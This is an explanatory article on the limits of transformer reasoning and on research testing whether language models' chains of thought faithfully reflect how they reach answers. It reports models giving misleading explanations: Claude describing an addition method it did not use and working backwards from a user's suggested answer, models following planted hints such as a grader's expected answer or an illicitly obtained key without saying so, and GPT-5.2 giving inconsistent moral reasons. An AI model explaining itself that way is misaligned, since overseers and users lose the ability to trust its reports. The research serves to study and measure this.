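The proofs for long chains show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the symbol that the machine writes and the direction in which it moves. To find what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. Attention can do all of this in one pass, so each step of the machine takes one token.

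These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. For example, when He and colleagues trained small models to leave out some of the written arrangements, accuracy stayed at chance. A model can easily combine a few rearrangements in one pass, so the obstacle must have been training. The proofs also assume that a model carries out every step perfectly, but real models make small errors that accumulate over a long chain.

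A model's reasoning steps don't have to be in words. Experimental models called looped transformers send their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can match a chain of thought using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. Long sequential problems therefore require many passes, but the theorems don't require the output of each pass to be readable by people. Even when the steps are in words, the theorems don't require the text to be a faithful account of the reasoning.

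As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model can instead write a short program and have an ordinary computer carry out the sequential steps. The model then writes much less text, and the main risk becomes a mistake in the program. Using a program doesn't let it solve any problem that it couldn't solve with an unlimited chain of thought.

### Which conjectures the limits rest on

"Impossible" in this table means that no single transformer can solve the problem at every size.

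| Problem | One pass | With a chain of thought | With tools | Unproved conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following three cups | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Following five cups | Impossible | Possible with about n steps | Possible | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Checking whether a route exists through one-way streets | Impossible | Possible with about n² steps | Possible | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Working out what follows from a set of if–then rules | Impossible | Possible with a fixed power of n steps | Possible | TC⁰ ≠ P |
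| Checking whether a set of true-or-false constraints has a solution | Impossible | Only if the chain grows faster than any fixed power of n | Only if running time grows that fast | P ≠ NP |
| Deciding whether any given program will stop | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | None |

(NL is a class in which the route problem is among the hardest.)

None of these limits assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. It held that the time needed for a standard form of the constraint problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

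2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but still much faster than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the old hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. A computer can simulate a chain of t tokens in roughly t² steps, so under this hypothesis a chain that solved every 3-SAT problem would also need more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) tokens.

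The refutation did more damage to proofs about the speed of attention. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a prompt twice as long takes four times as much computation. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (September 2026) reported that essentially all earlier proofs that no method could be substantially faster assumed the strong version of the hypothesis, as did its own proof. The refutation came a month later, so these proofs can no longer rely on that assumption.

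Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, obtain a similar bound from a different conjecture, the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which holds that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes about as long as checking every pair. The bound applies when the lists of numbers that represent tokens in attention get longer as the prompt does. For lists of only two or three numbers, Huang and Chen give an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the length of the prompt. These results concern how much computation it takes to reason over long texts, not which problems a model can solve.

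A conjecture that researchers had relied on since 1999 turned out to be false, and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ could in principle be false too. Proofs that need no conjecture would be safer, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such proofs for general computation as far beyond current techniques.

### Combining two facts in a single pass

A two-step question is well within the limits of one pass. For example, answering "In which country was the author of *Pippi Longstocking* born?" takes one fact to get from the book to Astrid Lindgren and another to get from Lindgren to Sweden. Pan and colleagues describe experiments that traced such questions through a model's layers. Early layers identified the connecting item, called the bridge (here, Lindgren), and later layers used it to find the answer.

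This can fail in several ways. Sometimes the model identifies the bridge so late that too few layers remain to retrieve the other fact. Researchers corrected many of these errors by copying the numbers from a late layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the pass again. In other cases the signal for the bridge is stronger than the signal for the answer, so the model might answer this question with "Astrid Lindgren". Some Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge but often failed to apply the next fact to it.

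Training doesn't produce this ability automatically. In experiments, small models first memorised individual answers and only later, often abruptly, developed a procedure that worked for new combinations. They did so sooner when the training data contained many combined facts for each single fact, but ordinary text often contains too few. The amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, although starting with easier examples reduced it.

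A model asked where the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born could answer "Sweden" without using the fact that Astrid Lindgren wrote it, because the book and the country appear together in many texts. The same shortcut might give "Peru" for the author of the Paddington books, because the bear comes from there, but Michael Bond was born in England. Researchers can sometimes detect the shortcut by checking whether the author appears in the model's internal representations. In arithmetic, some models treated subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when researchers shuffled the sentences.

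These failures are not theoretical limits, and they don't depend on a conjecture. A model with a chain of thought can write "Astrid Lindgren" and then answer a one-step question about her, and a model with a search engine can look up both facts.

### Two findings from 2023

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell as problems required longer sequences of dependent steps. The researchers concluded that transformers were matching fragments of calculations seen in training instead of learning the general procedure.

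This was a fair description of those models, but a transformer can in principle multiply in one pass, because multiplication belongs to TC⁰. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a small, old model, to write out its working and then gradually removed the written steps. The model then multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any working, whereas ordinary training had failed beyond four digits. The original failure therefore came from what the models had learned, and a model that can run a calculator can avoid it.

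*The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, reported that models trained on a fact in one direction often couldn't use it in the other. GPT-4 could name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but when given the mother, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could usually reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem lay in retrieving what they had learned in training. Olga Golovneva and colleagues found in 2024 that also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact, made them far better at such questions. This isn't a proven limit either, and giving the model a search engine avoids it.

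### Problems that no program can solve

Some proofs cover every computer program, so they still apply when a model uses a chain of thought or tools. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use such proofs to argue that language models will always produce some false statements. One proof takes a list of models and defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but it defines the true answers to contradict the models, so we can infer little from it about how models answer questions that people want answered.

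Another theorem in the paper is that every model on the list can be wrong infinitely often. Its proof contains a small error. It chooses which model to contradict on question k with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. A formula that selected every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

The paper's argument from the halting problem is more substantial. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a model gave only finitely many wrong answers to this question, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing ruled out. A model that must answer either "stops" or "doesn't stop" is therefore wrong infinitely often. The argument doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it assumes that the model can't reply "I don't know". A model that could give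 that reply could avoid every false answer.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Declining has a cost too, as a theorem from the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing shows. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a false answer, though it may abstain.
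- **Trust:** a certain group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Call the system A, and suppose that its job is to judge whether programs always stop. The proof constructs a program G that refers to A. G receives another program, P, and a record, T, of A's calculations about P. It then does the following:

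1. It checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops. If not, G stops.
2. If so, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's output.

Someone who trusts A can prove that G always stops. The record is finite, so checking it takes finite time, and G could run forever only in step 2. G reaches step 2 only if A has concluded that P always stops. Since A is accurate, P does stop, and so does G.

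A can't reach this conclusion itself. Suppose it did, and let T be the record of its reasoning. Given the pair (G, T), G would reach step 2 and have to run G on (G, T), which is the calculation it is already doing. To stop, G would have to finish that calculation and then return something different from its own output, which is impossible. G would therefore never stop, and A's conclusion would be false. An accurate A must abstain, so it fails to solve a problem that a person who trusts it can solve.

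The theorem does not depend on any unproven conjecture, and A can be anything that runs as a program, including a language model with a chain of thought and a proof assistant. Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but the new version would have its own G. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that state probabilities, where each stated probability only has to be within 25 percentage points of the true one. For any such system that always finishes its calculations, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

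The definitions are so strict that they exclude most of what people want from AI. A system that made one mistake in a trillion answers wouldn't count as accurate, and one that matched people on everything except G wouldn't count as human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The role of trust is the weakest point in any broader reading of the theorem. If people trust A because it has passed a million tests, they can prove only that G always stops if A is accurate. Nothing prevents A from producing the same conditional proof. People get further only by assuming that A is accurate, so the theorem doesn't show that they have a reasoning skill A lacks.

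### Whether people share the limit

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of statements that a machine can't prove, so human thought can't be the work of a machine. Panigrahy and Sharan don't make this claim, and they note that many critics reject it. A central objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, so they can't apply the argument to themselves.

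In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert that sentence. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but anyone else can see that it is true, even if they reason no better than he does, because the sentence isn't about them. Similarly, if a program could simulate a person's reasoning, Panigrahy and Sharan's construction would produce a G for that person. Someone who trusted that person completely could prove that G always stops, but the person couldn't reach that conclusion without error. Whether a program could simulate a person is disputed, so the theorem doesn't settle whether people share the limit.

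In practice, people avoid the conflict because they aren't accurate in the theorem's sense. They make mistakes, and others trust them only up to a point. An AI system could match human reasoning if it were also fallible and trusted only up to a point. Turing made a similar point to the London Mathematical Society in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

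## Whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer

Researchers test a language model's explanations indirectly because they can't look up its real reasons. They may introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, alter the explanation and see whether the answer changes, or test whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. For a few very simple tasks, they can also trace the calculation inside the network and compare it with the model's explanation.

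### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. The model runs two calculations in parallel, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. Together they determine the answer. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

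If a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. The researchers found that Claude had used a different method, although the one it describes is correct and a plausible account of what it did. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such guidance.

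Other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. Five hours after nine o'clock, the hour hand of an ordinary clock points to 2. In the same way, moving 9 places on from 6 on a dial with ten marks leads to 5, the last digit of 15.

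Claude's explanation is as good as a faithful one for someone who only wants to check the sum, but it is a poor guide to how Claude could go wrong. A user who believed it would expect mistakes to come from forgotten carries, when they might come from a bad estimate.

Tracing can also confirm an explanation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the trace showed the same step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign that it had. If the user suggested a final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it. In one case the suggested answer was 4 and the last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude gave the cosine as 0.8.

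Tracing a model's computation comes closer than any other method to comparing an explanation with the process it describes. But even on short prompts, tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, so a calculation missing from the trace may still have happened. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. Chains of thought can run to thousands of words, so most tests of faithfulness rely on the model's behaviour instead.

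### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but gave reasons that never mentioned the pattern. This design is useful because the researchers planted the pattern themselves and so know one real cause of the answer.

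Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint in the prompt.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

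In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint only moved that option to first place and changed few answers. The other five changed 10,276 answers in total. Young used two classifiers to judge the chains of thought, Claude Sonnet 4 and a keyword search backed up by a panel of three other models.

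| Hint | What the prompt contains | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | A claim that the model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data tag containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
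| Grader | The answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | An answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude as the judge, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes this increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Even a small change in a study's design can therefore affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does.

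Some of the answer changes that models didn't acknowledge may be due to chance. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If a model switches to the hinted option by chance, it has no influence from the hint to acknowledge. The hint that only reordered the options gives a rough estimate of how often this happens, with 186 answers moving to the target. If 186 of the consistency hint's 650 changes were also due to chance, the acknowledgement rate for the rest could be as high as 50%. The same correction could add about ten percentage points to the rate for the metadata hint and about five for each of the other three.

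Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint helps. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The model may mention harmful hints more often because they conflict with its working, which gives it something to discuss. If so, tests that use harmful hints would overstate how often models acknowledge ordinary influences.

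### Why two classifiers give different rates

The last two columns of the table describe the same chains of thought. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a keyword search alone found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. The keyword search and the panel together found them in 82.6%, while Claude found them in 69.7%.

Most of the disagreement is about whether mentioning a hint is enough for a chain of thought to count as faithful. Suppose a chain notes that the professor favours C, works through the chemistry, and settles on C. A keyword search finds "professor" and counts the hint as acknowledged. Claude was told to decide whether the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer, and here the chain presents the chemistry as the reason. For the professor hint, the combined keyword and panel method counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude rejected, while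 Claude counted only two as faithful that the combined method rejected.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two classifiers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each assigned its verdicts at random but kept its own overall rate. For the professor hint, they agreed on 56.5% of cases and would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so κ is only 0.06. For the grader hint, κ is 0.42.

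The choice of classifier can also change which model looks more faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the keyword and panel method but seventh by Claude's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Other models ranked similarly under both methods, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in the top two and Seed-1.6-Flash last.

Young doesn't claim that either classifier is right. The stricter question is closer to what faithfulness means, because an explanation that mentions an influence but describes it as having no role is still misleading. But the stricter question is harder to answer, and Young checked the classifiers only against each other, not against human judgements. Readers can best interpret a rate from a hint test alongside the exact question put to the classifier.

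Users often see only the final answer and a short justification, which reveal much less than the chain of thought. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both the chain of thought and the answer text for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint.

| Keywords in the chain of thought | Keywords in the visible answer | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
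| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had hint-related keywords in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 visible answers. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which may appear by chance in a chain of several thousand tokens but probably not in a short answer. Still, chance can't easily explain such a large difference. When a model explains itself in its visible answer, it can therefore omit an influence that it has just written about in its chain of thought.

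### Editing the chain of thought

Another approach is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced four such tests in 2023. The museum problem, in which five steps lead to the answer "No", shows how they work.

| Test | What the researcher does | Expected result if the model relies on its chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | Cuts the chain off after the first line and asks for an answer | The answer may change |
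| Adding a mistake | Changes the local arrival time from 12:05 to 11:05 and lets the model continue | The answer becomes "Yes" |
| Filler | Replaces the whole chain with dots | The answer may change |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first lines and lets the model continue | The answer stays "No" |

Lanham and colleagues found that Claude models relied on their chains of thought much more for some tasks than for others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the tests by how far the probability of the original answer fell. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, replacing the whole chain with filler lowered this probability by only about 15 percentage points on elementary science questions. This suggests the model would have chosen many of the same answers without writing out any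 reasoning.

These tests measure whether the text affects the answer, which is not quite the same as whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning. A model can depend on its chain of thought for reasons that the chain doesn't state. It can also fail a test while reasoning well. If a model corrects 11:05 back to 12:05 without writing the correction, and answers "No", the test counts its chain as unfaithful. A strong model that has written the first three lines of the museum problem may also be able to do the last two in a single pass. Cutting the chain there wouldn't change its answer, even though the missing lines would have described its reasoning correctly. Models also increasingly solve problems without any visible reasoning, so these tests have no text to edit.

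Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used early answering to find out when a model settles on its answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions, and compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from an unfinished chain of thought:

- They interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict the final answer.
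- They asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text so far and identify the answer that it had committed to, if any.

On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could find a committed answer in the text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this difference by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text lagged behind its internal state.

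Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in text after it has become confident internally. The word suggests more pretence than the evidence supports, because an argument that gives its reasons first states its conclusion late, and people who are sure of an answer may still check it. The results do show that much of the text on easy questions wasn't needed to produce the answer. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe predicted its answer with high confidence, they used up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

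Some of the text did reflect real changes in the model's confidence. Remarks about having made a mistake or suddenly seeing the solution appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in confidence, though not always at the same moment. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict the largest model's answer much earlier than the smallest one's, so a large model may not need a chain of thought that a small model needs.

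### Looking below the text

Martin Tutek and colleagues proposed in 2025 to edit the model instead of its text. They take one step of a chain of thought, adjust the model's parameters until it has partly unlearned the knowledge in that step, and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model probably used that knowledge. This comes closer to the model's internal reasons than editing the text does, but it can't detect an influence that the chain never mentions. Sun and colleagues point out that the method is also hard to apply to mathematics, because making a model unlearn a number or a plus sign would disrupt many other calculations.

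Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the links between steps. They first work out which earlier steps each step logically needs. In the museum problem, the arrival at the door at 12:25 needs the local time of 12:05, whereas the last admission at 12:15 needs only the information in the question. They then estimate how strongly the model's probability of writing each step depends on the earlier text. If D₂ is the information that comes from the steps it needs and D₁ is the extra information from the rest of the text, the unfaithful share is

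D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

A high share means the model relies on earlier text that it doesn't present as support for its argument. Some of this reliance may be harmless, since earlier lines also influence wording and notation.

Across mathematical and factual problems, models were less certain of answers with a high unfaithful share. But the share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether an answer was right, so a correct answer is little evidence that the written reasoning produced it.

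*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging whether a model's explanation is faithful. One was a classifier that tracks how the model's internal states develop as it writes, and the other was a language model that read only the text. On five sets of examples, the classifier averaged about 74% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The language model scored about 58%. One would expect this gap if unfaithful explanations are plausible, because the fault isn't visible in the text. But the classifier learned from examples already labelled "faithful" or "unfaithful", so its results can't resolve disagreements about what those labels should mean.

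### Incomplete or false

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Suppose the museum question began with the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Yes". A model might then take the 45-minute rule to apply only to groups, write that down, and answer "Yes". Its chain of thought would omit the professor's influence but show where the reasoning went wrong.

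Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as false. They point out that a network's computation is spread across many components, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint. In many settings, over 20% of the chains that failed to mention it passed the filler test, meaning the answer changed when dots replaced the chain. For one Llama model, at least half of those that could be tested passed the unlearning test.

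Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a hint could act through a chain of thought that never mentions it. They paired the original question, without the hint, with the chain the model wrote when it had the hint. If this makes the hinted answer more likely, the chain must have carried some of the hint's effect. They found such effects. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the related possibility that a hint slightly biases many sentences instead of causing one obvious error. It proposes testing this by restarting the model from different points in the chain and seeing how the range of final answers shifts.

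Their remaining argument uses a measure called faithful@k, which adapts pass@k. They generate up to 128 responses to a hinted question and keep the n responses that give the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things from a. For the professor hint, one model's score approached 0.9 with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model's silence was often a matter of what it had selected for a brief explanation.

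This argument is weaker than the others. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would also score about 0.9 with 16 attempts, but a user normally sees only one explanation. Extra attempts made almost no difference for two less conspicuous hints (a data tag and a set of black squares beside the suggested option).

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted hint doesn't make every stated step false, so a 25% acknowledgement rate doesn't mean that 75% of the reasoning is made up. But an incomplete explanation can mislead as badly as a false one. A reader of the museum answer would think the model had reached "Yes" independently, when it had followed the professor. The explanation gives a reader enough to find a faulty step, but not enough to decide whether the answer counts as a second opinion.

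### Predicting what the model will do next

Another problem with hint tests is that they work only on models that fall for the hint, and fewer do as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test without this problem. If an explanation reveals how a model makes its decisions, reading it should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

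Suppose a model concludes that a 45-year-old patient has no heart disease and explains that his youth was important. The researchers then choose another patient from the same medical dataset whose description differs in no more than two features, such as age. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will conclude about this patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

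NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 80%, they remove 5 of the 25 percentage points of error, so NSG is 0.20. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made prediction worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested, with NSG from 11% to 37% and accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. Faithfulness increased with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

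A perfect score was impossible because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers collected many answers from two of the models to work out the highest score an ideal predictor could have reached. This limit was 78% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual score of 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for some of the missing information, but the explanations could have included most of it.

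Explanations were much more useful for diabetes diagnosis, where NSG averaged 43% across the models, than for moral dilemmas, where it averaged 6%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the principle still required the car to stay on course, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

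The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the frontier models they list, and in 15% for the smallest Qwen model. The traffic dilemma looks like an attempt to hide a bias, but most of the failures seem to occur because a complicated judgement is hard to put into words. In predictions of people's income, for example, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but no more common when sex, race or age did.

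Prediction tests can also miss false explanations, because an explanation can help predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would lead a predictor to expect the correct total for any other sum, and Claude would usually give it. NSG wouldn't expose the false account either, because the predictor could do the sum without the explanation. The test is most informative when the right answer is uncertain and the model has to weigh several factors. Its results also depend on which similar cases are chosen, and an average over thousands of them gives little assurance about any single explanation.

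### What a model knows about itself

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is sensible. Any competent observer could suggest why a patient's age matters to a diagnosis without knowing anything about the model that made it. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their own behaviour with reasons an observer could also suggest. To test whether models do any better, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

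| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Self-explanations had an advantage in every model family, even over explanations from stronger models. Part of this advantage could come from the chain of thought, which a model can consult when it explains itself. But the Gemma models, which don't write one, also had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues regard this as evidence of introspection, meaning a model has some access to its own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

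The advantage of self-explanations is real but small. An outsider's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so any capable observer could supply most of what made self-explanations useful. The advantage could also arise without introspection. A model's answers and explanations come from the same parameters, so the factors it tends to mention may resemble the ones that influence its decisions, even if it has no access to how it reached a particular answer.

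The addition case suggests how limited any such access is. Claude could do the sum easily but had no apparent knowledge of its own method. Knowledge of which factors influence a decision may be easier to attain than knowledge of the procedure that combines them. For many purposes, such as checking whether a loan decision depended on the applicant's age, the factors matter more than the procedure.

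### Whether training for one measure improves the others

Developers can train models to give explanations that score better on a test of faithfulness. If different tests of faithfulness measure the same property, improving the score on one should improve the scores on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with three small models and two sets of questions, one on elementary science and one on logic. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

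The gains from training on one test carried over only partly to others. Training on the unlearning test usually improved scores on tests that examine the text (24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions). Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons. Training on one of those four tests improved scores on another less often, in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions, where chance would give about 36.

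Two of the tests seem to conflict. Models that had learned to react to inserted mistakes did worse on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 comparisons. A likely reason is that a model scores well on the first test by reacting to changes in its chain of thought, and on the second by not reacting to them. A faithful reasoner should react only to changes in meaning, but a model can score well on the first test by reacting to every change.

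The improvements were also small. On the science questions, training directly on the unlearning test added about five percentage points to the share of steps that affected the answer. Accuracy rose on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic ones. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that existing measures don't all capture the same notion of faithfulness, so a good score on one can be misleading.

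Training a model to explain itself more faithfully doesn't always carry over to new tasks. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested several styles of explanation, including attribution, in which the model names the words that mattered most to its answer. Training in this style on classifying the sentiment of tweets also made explanations more faithful on tasks about news topics and logical inference. Training did not reliably help on other tasks when the model had to either mark words for removal or rewrite the text to change its own answer.

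Even when a method produces faithful explanations, users may prefer less faithful ones. Sun describes a system that explains why a model is uncertain about a factual claim by pointing to passages of evidence that agree or conflict. One version kept strictly to the passages that appeared to influence the model, and the other followed them more loosely. The strict version was more faithful, but people found the looser one more helpful. A developer who chose between them by user ratings would therefore pick the less faithful one.

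## Correct answers without a correct or understandable justification

An explanation can be faithful and still be a poor justification, as when a model accurately reports the rule it used but the rule gave the right answer only by luck. A model may also define a concept perfectly and then fail to apply it. A formal proof can be valid at every step without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. The first two cases cast doubt on what the model understands, while the third raises the question of whether people also have to understand the proof.

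### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores normally depend only on the grid the solver produces. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked models to state the rule, using ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks about concepts such as "inside and outside". They classed a rule as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them.

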